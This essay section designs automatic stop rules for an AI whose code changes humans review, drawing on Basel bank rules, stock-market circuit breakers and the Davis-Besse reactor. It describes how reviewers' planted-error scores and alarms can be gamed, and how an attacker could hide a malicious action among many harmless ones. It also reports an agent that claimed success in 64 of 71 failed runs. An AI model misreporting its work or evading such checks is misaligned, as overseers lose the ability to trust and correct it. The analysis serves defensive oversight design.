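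Twenty planted errors a week may be enough if a lapse is large. Suppose reviewers catch 65% of planted errors in a sound week and 40% in a lapsed one, and the alarm goes off when they catch fewer than 10. It would go off in about 5% of sound weeks and 76% of lapsed ones, which is close to the rates in the previous example. If a lapse only lowered detection to 60%, the alarm would go off in about 13% of lapsed weeks. The team could pool five weeks to get 100 planted errors, but four sound weeks would then dilute a lapse to 40% in the fifth, and the pooled detection rate would fall only from 65% to 60%.

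The team should use the lower end of the interval for the corrected counter. After a result of 10 out of 20, the team would subtract 30% of the reviewed changes instead of 50%. This gives the team a reason to run larger tests, since more certainty lets the AI run for longer.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors, perhaps because the same person writes them all or they arrive at the same time of day. Suppose reviewers recognise 60% of the planted errors, reject all of those, and catch 13.6% of the rest. Their score is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.136, or about 65%, which is what the team expects in a sound week. But they catch only 13.6% of real problems. For the batch of 50,000, the team would estimate that 17 harmful changes were left when there were really 43.

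To detect this, the team could compare how often reviewers catch familiar kinds of planted error with how often they catch new kinds written by a different author. If they catch 80% of the familiar ones and 20% of the new ones, the overall score mostly measures how well they know the test. Anthropic's work with Apollo Research is a good model. Apollo shared one set of successful attacks so that Anthropic could strengthen its check, then tested the check on another set that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened check caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the original had caught. Reviewers could likewise learn from old planted errors, as long as the score that controls the AI comes from new ones.

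### One threshold or three zones

Bank regulators have faced almost the same problem. Large banks may use their own models to estimate how much they could lose in a day, and the estimate helps determine how much capital they must hold. A bank therefore benefits from a model that underestimates risk. International rules require the estimate to cover the loss on 99% of days. Regulators count the exceptions, days when the loss exceeds the estimate, over 250 trading days, and an accurate model should average 2.5 of them.

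The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* sets out how often each possible threshold would be wrong.

| Reject a model at | Accurate models rejected | Models covering 98% of days accepted | Models covering 97% of days accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 exceptions | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% |
| 5 exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 7 exceptions | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
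| 10 exceptions | 0.0% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

No threshold keeps both kinds of error low, so the Basel Committee rejected a single threshold and uses three zones. With up to four exceptions, nothing happens. From five to nine, the bank's capital multiplier rises in steps from 1.50 to as much as 1.92, and the regulator should let the bank explain itself before acting. At ten, the multiplier rises automatically to 2.00, or the regulator may ban the model.

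The AI team could do the same with its 20 planted errors. If reviewers catch 10 or more, the AI continues. If they catch 8 or 9, it slows down while the team runs a second test. If they catch 7 or fewer, it stops. A sound team would face a full stop in 0.6% of weeks, while a lapse would cause a full stop 42% of the time and a slowdown 34% of the time. If lapses occur in 2% of weeks, nearly six in ten full stops would reflect a real lapse, compared with about one in eight slowdowns, so the harsher response would rest on stronger evidence.

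Sending more of the AI's work to people during a slowdown could make things worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who works perfectly up to a certain number of reviews and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw everything, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only 64% of actions. An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious action among many harmless ones. The result follows from an assumption about fatigue, not from a study of real people, but it is a good reason to reduce the AI's output instead of increasing the reviewers' load.

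The Basel rules also share a flaw with the original improvements counter, because they count a loss slightly above the estimate and a ruinous one as one exception each. The team could reduce this problem by planting errors of different severity and requiring reviewers to catch nearly all the worst ones.

### Combining several measures

The team could also use three alarms, based on planted errors, review time and a recheck of approved changes. Suppose each goes off in 80% of lapsed weeks and 5% of sound ones, and their errors are independent. The last column shows what happens if someone games two of the alarms so that they go off no more often in lapsed weeks than in sound ones.

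| Stop the AI when | Lapses caught | Sound weeks stopped | Stops that are real | Lapses caught after gaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any alarm goes off | 99% | 14% | 12% | 82% |
| At least two go off | 90% | 0.7% | 72% | 8% |
| All three go off | 51% | 0.01% | 99% | 0.2% |

Stopping the AI only when two alarms go off looks best as long as nobody games two of them. Stopping it when any alarm goes off works well even when alarms are gamed, but it produces many false stops. A reasonable compromise is to slow the AI when one alarm goes off, stop it when two do, and stop it automatically whenever the alarm that is hardest to game goes off.

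The example also assumes that the three measures are independent, which is generous. A reviewer who stops reading will affect all three, which helps detection, but a busy release week could cause three false alarms at once. The team should at least avoid averaging the measures, because an average could hide a bad score. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires banks to count exceptions twice, once with their actual losses and once with the losses they would have had if they hadn't traded that day, and to use the higher count.

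### Published thresholds

Stock exchanges have the best-known automatic limits. In the US, trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The thresholds are public, and nobody has to decide whether to apply them. They took a long time to get right, as the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes.

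The first version, introduced in 1988 after the 1987 crash, halted trading when the Dow Jones index fell 250 points, which was then about 12%. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. Exchanges raised the limit to 350 points in early 1997, but when it first halted trading that October, the market was down only 4.5%. The market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. A fixed limit on training compute has the same problem. Exchanges switched to percentages in 1998 and set the first threshold at 10%. This proved too high in May 2010, when the market fell about 9% and recovered within minutes without a halt. The present thresholds followed in 2012.

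In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% threshold triggered trading halts on four days. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts worked as intended and appeared to calm the market. Its members came from exchanges, an industry regulator and trading firms, so it was partly judging its own rules. Nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts. But the mechanics clearly worked, since more than 9,000 securities stopped trading promptly and every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

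China's version failed within a week. From January 2016, a 5% fall halted trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) describes how prices reached both thresholds on the first day, the second only seven minutes after trading resumed. Three days later prices reached both again, and the whole session lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that day. Lee and Shen (2016) reported that its spokesman said the rule's negative effect had outweighed the positive one.

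One explanation is a magnet effect, in which investors who fear that a halt will trap them sell before it comes, pushing prices towards the threshold. In the economists' model, data from before a limit existed will therefore underestimate how often the limit will take effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) also report supporting evidence from real markets in the final version of the paper. But the WFE, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders in March 2020 tended to hold back just before the halts. It is also disputed whether the effect occurred in China.

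The warning about old data probably matters more to the AI team than the magnet effect itself, because the false alarm rate from a trial run may change once a stop has consequences. Engineers might rush changes through before an expected stop, or review more carefully to avoid one.

An approval rate is also much easier to move than a share index. A trader would have to shift the share prices of 500 large companies to affect the US trigger, while an engineer can raise an approval rate with a click, so publishing a threshold is much safer for share prices than for approvals. The team could keep its threshold secret, but then outsiders couldn't check that it had followed its rule, and the AI might work out the threshold anyway. It seems better to publish the thresholds and responses, and to keep secret which changes are planted and when.

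### Delays, missing data and resets

The number of changes per reviewer and the results of planted errors are available within days, but the count of harmful changes discovered later may take months. If one change in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers catch 13.6% of those, each week of delay lets through about six more harmful changes. At 10,000 changes an hour, each day of delay would let through around 200. The automatic stop therefore has to depend on the early measures, though the team still needs the late ones to check whether the early ones are any good.

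Asking the AI whether something has gone wrong is quick but unreliable. In the experiments with *CURA*, the agent reported finishing the task in 64 of 71 failed runs and never reported a failure. The external alarm typically gave 31 steps of warning.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) lists lagging indicators, bias and the complete loss of a sensor among the ways a control system's sensing can fail. Losing a sensor is especially dangerous if the rule lets the AI continue when data is missing. Suppose the team skips its test in half of the lapsed weeks, perhaps because everyone is too busy. The alarm's detection rate then falls from 80% to 40%, even though the test is no less accurate.

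Under the Basel Committee's rules, a day on which a bank can't calculate its loss or its estimate counts as an exception. The team could similarly count a planted error with no recorded response as a miss. If the software loses two responses, the AI will probably keep running, but if nobody runs the test, the score is 0 out of 20 and the AI stops. The US market trigger relies instead on running the S&P 500 calculation in three data centres. The MWCB Working Group still considered the calculation a single point of failure and recommended that an independent organisation calculate the index separately.

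After a stop, somebody must decide when the AI can start again, and it shouldn't be the AI, the reviewers whose scores caused the stop, or a manager with a release due. Even a test run honestly can be too easy to pass if the team may repeat it. A team that still catches only 40% of planted errors has a 24% chance of catching at least 10 out of 20, and a 57% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. Requiring 13 out of 20 lowers the chance of passing at least once in three attempts to about 6%, but a recovered team would then fail its first attempt 40% of the time.

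Banks face a stricter rule. If a trading desk's model fails a test of how closely it tracks the desk's real profits and losses, the desk must use a standard method until it gets a good result on the test and meets the limits on exceptions over the past 12 months. A year would be far too long for most AI projects, but requiring a sustained record is sensible. Independent auditors could also examine the team, as in a comprehension audit, before the AI restarts.

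The team should review its rule after near misses as well as stops. In a rule filing with the SEC, which regulates US securities markets, the exchanges agreed to review the market trigger whenever prices fall by 5%, even though trading halts only at 7%. For the AI team, a near miss might be a week when reviewers caught exactly 10 planted errors.

### The reactor with good ratings

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio is a clear warning about reassuring indicators. In March 2002, its owner discovered a pineapple-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Over several years, acid had eaten through the six-inch steel, leaving only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

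The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had rated the owner a "good performer" while the corrosion was spreading, so the plant received fewer inspections and questions. Inspectors had seen acid deposits on the lid and clogged air monitors, but didn't realise how serious they were. The NRC later acknowledged that its assessment had not considered all the available information. Lochbaum (2016), in *Rapid Regulator Response*, recalls that the agency announced one of its top ratings for the plant on the same day in April 2002 that it reported how badly the corrosion had reduced safety.

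The NRC's oversight programme resembles the AI team's trigger. It combines nearly 20 indicators, which plant owners report themselves, with inspection findings, and a table links the results to set responses (Union of Concerned Scientists [UCS], 2011). The programme could not help with a problem that no indicator measured and no inspector recognised.

Human judgement also failed. In 2001, after cracks appeared at another plant, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect them by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until its planned shutdown in March, and the two agreed on mid-February. The NRC estimated that the risk was above the level it generally accepted, and GAO found that even this estimate was too low. An automatic rule based on the flawed estimate would have shut the reactor sooner. But the estimate was so uncertain that GAO's experts questioned its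 value, so the rule might also have shut safe plants.

After the incident, the NRC changed some indicators and began to assess safety culture, meaning how seriously a plant's staff and managers treat safety problems. GAO reported that some in the industry worried this would make oversight too subjective. The worry is legitimate, because owners can plan for a number more easily than for an inspector's opinion, but the fixed indicators had not revealed the hole in the lid.

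### Is a crude trigger better than none?

A crude trigger can help because people under pressure tend to postpone a stop, as the NRC did, and a rule that everyone accepted in advance removes the negotiation. The trigger can be useful even if it catches only some of the problems. After gaming, the AI team's alarm still catches 6 of 20 lapses that would otherwise have continued. A team that has practised stopping will also be better at it in an emergency. The MWCB Working Group noted that market participants became more comfortable with the halts after experiencing several, and it recommended that firms take part in a test every year.

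The case against a trigger is that it can make people feel safer than they are. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Before anyone games the metric, a week without an alarm is reassuring because the chance of a lapse drops from 2% to 0.4%. After gaming, it drops only to 1.5%, but the team still sees no alarm and may relax just as much.

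The harm from this depends on how the team acts on its confidence. Suppose each undetected lapse lets through 10 harmful changes at the AI's normal speed, and a detected lapse lets through none. With no trigger, 20 lapses let through 200 harmful changes. If the team installs the trigger and runs the AI three times as fast because it feels protected, each undetected lapse lets through 30.

| | Normal speed | Three times as fast |
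| --- | --- | --- |
| No trigger | 200 | 600 |
| Working trigger (4 lapses missed) | 40 | 120 |
| Gamed trigger (14 lapses missed) | 140 | 420 |

At any given speed, even the gamed trigger is better than none. But a team that speeds up because it trusts a gamed trigger ends up with 420 harmful changes, compared with 200 if it had kept the AI slower and used no trigger. Speeding up cancels the trigger's benefit at about 1.4 times the original speed if the trigger is gamed, and at 5 times if it works. Since the team can't easily tell which one it has, it should not treat a run of quiet weeks as a reason to speed up the AI or cut other checks. It could allow a faster pace only after reviewers had caught enough new kinds of planted error at that pace.
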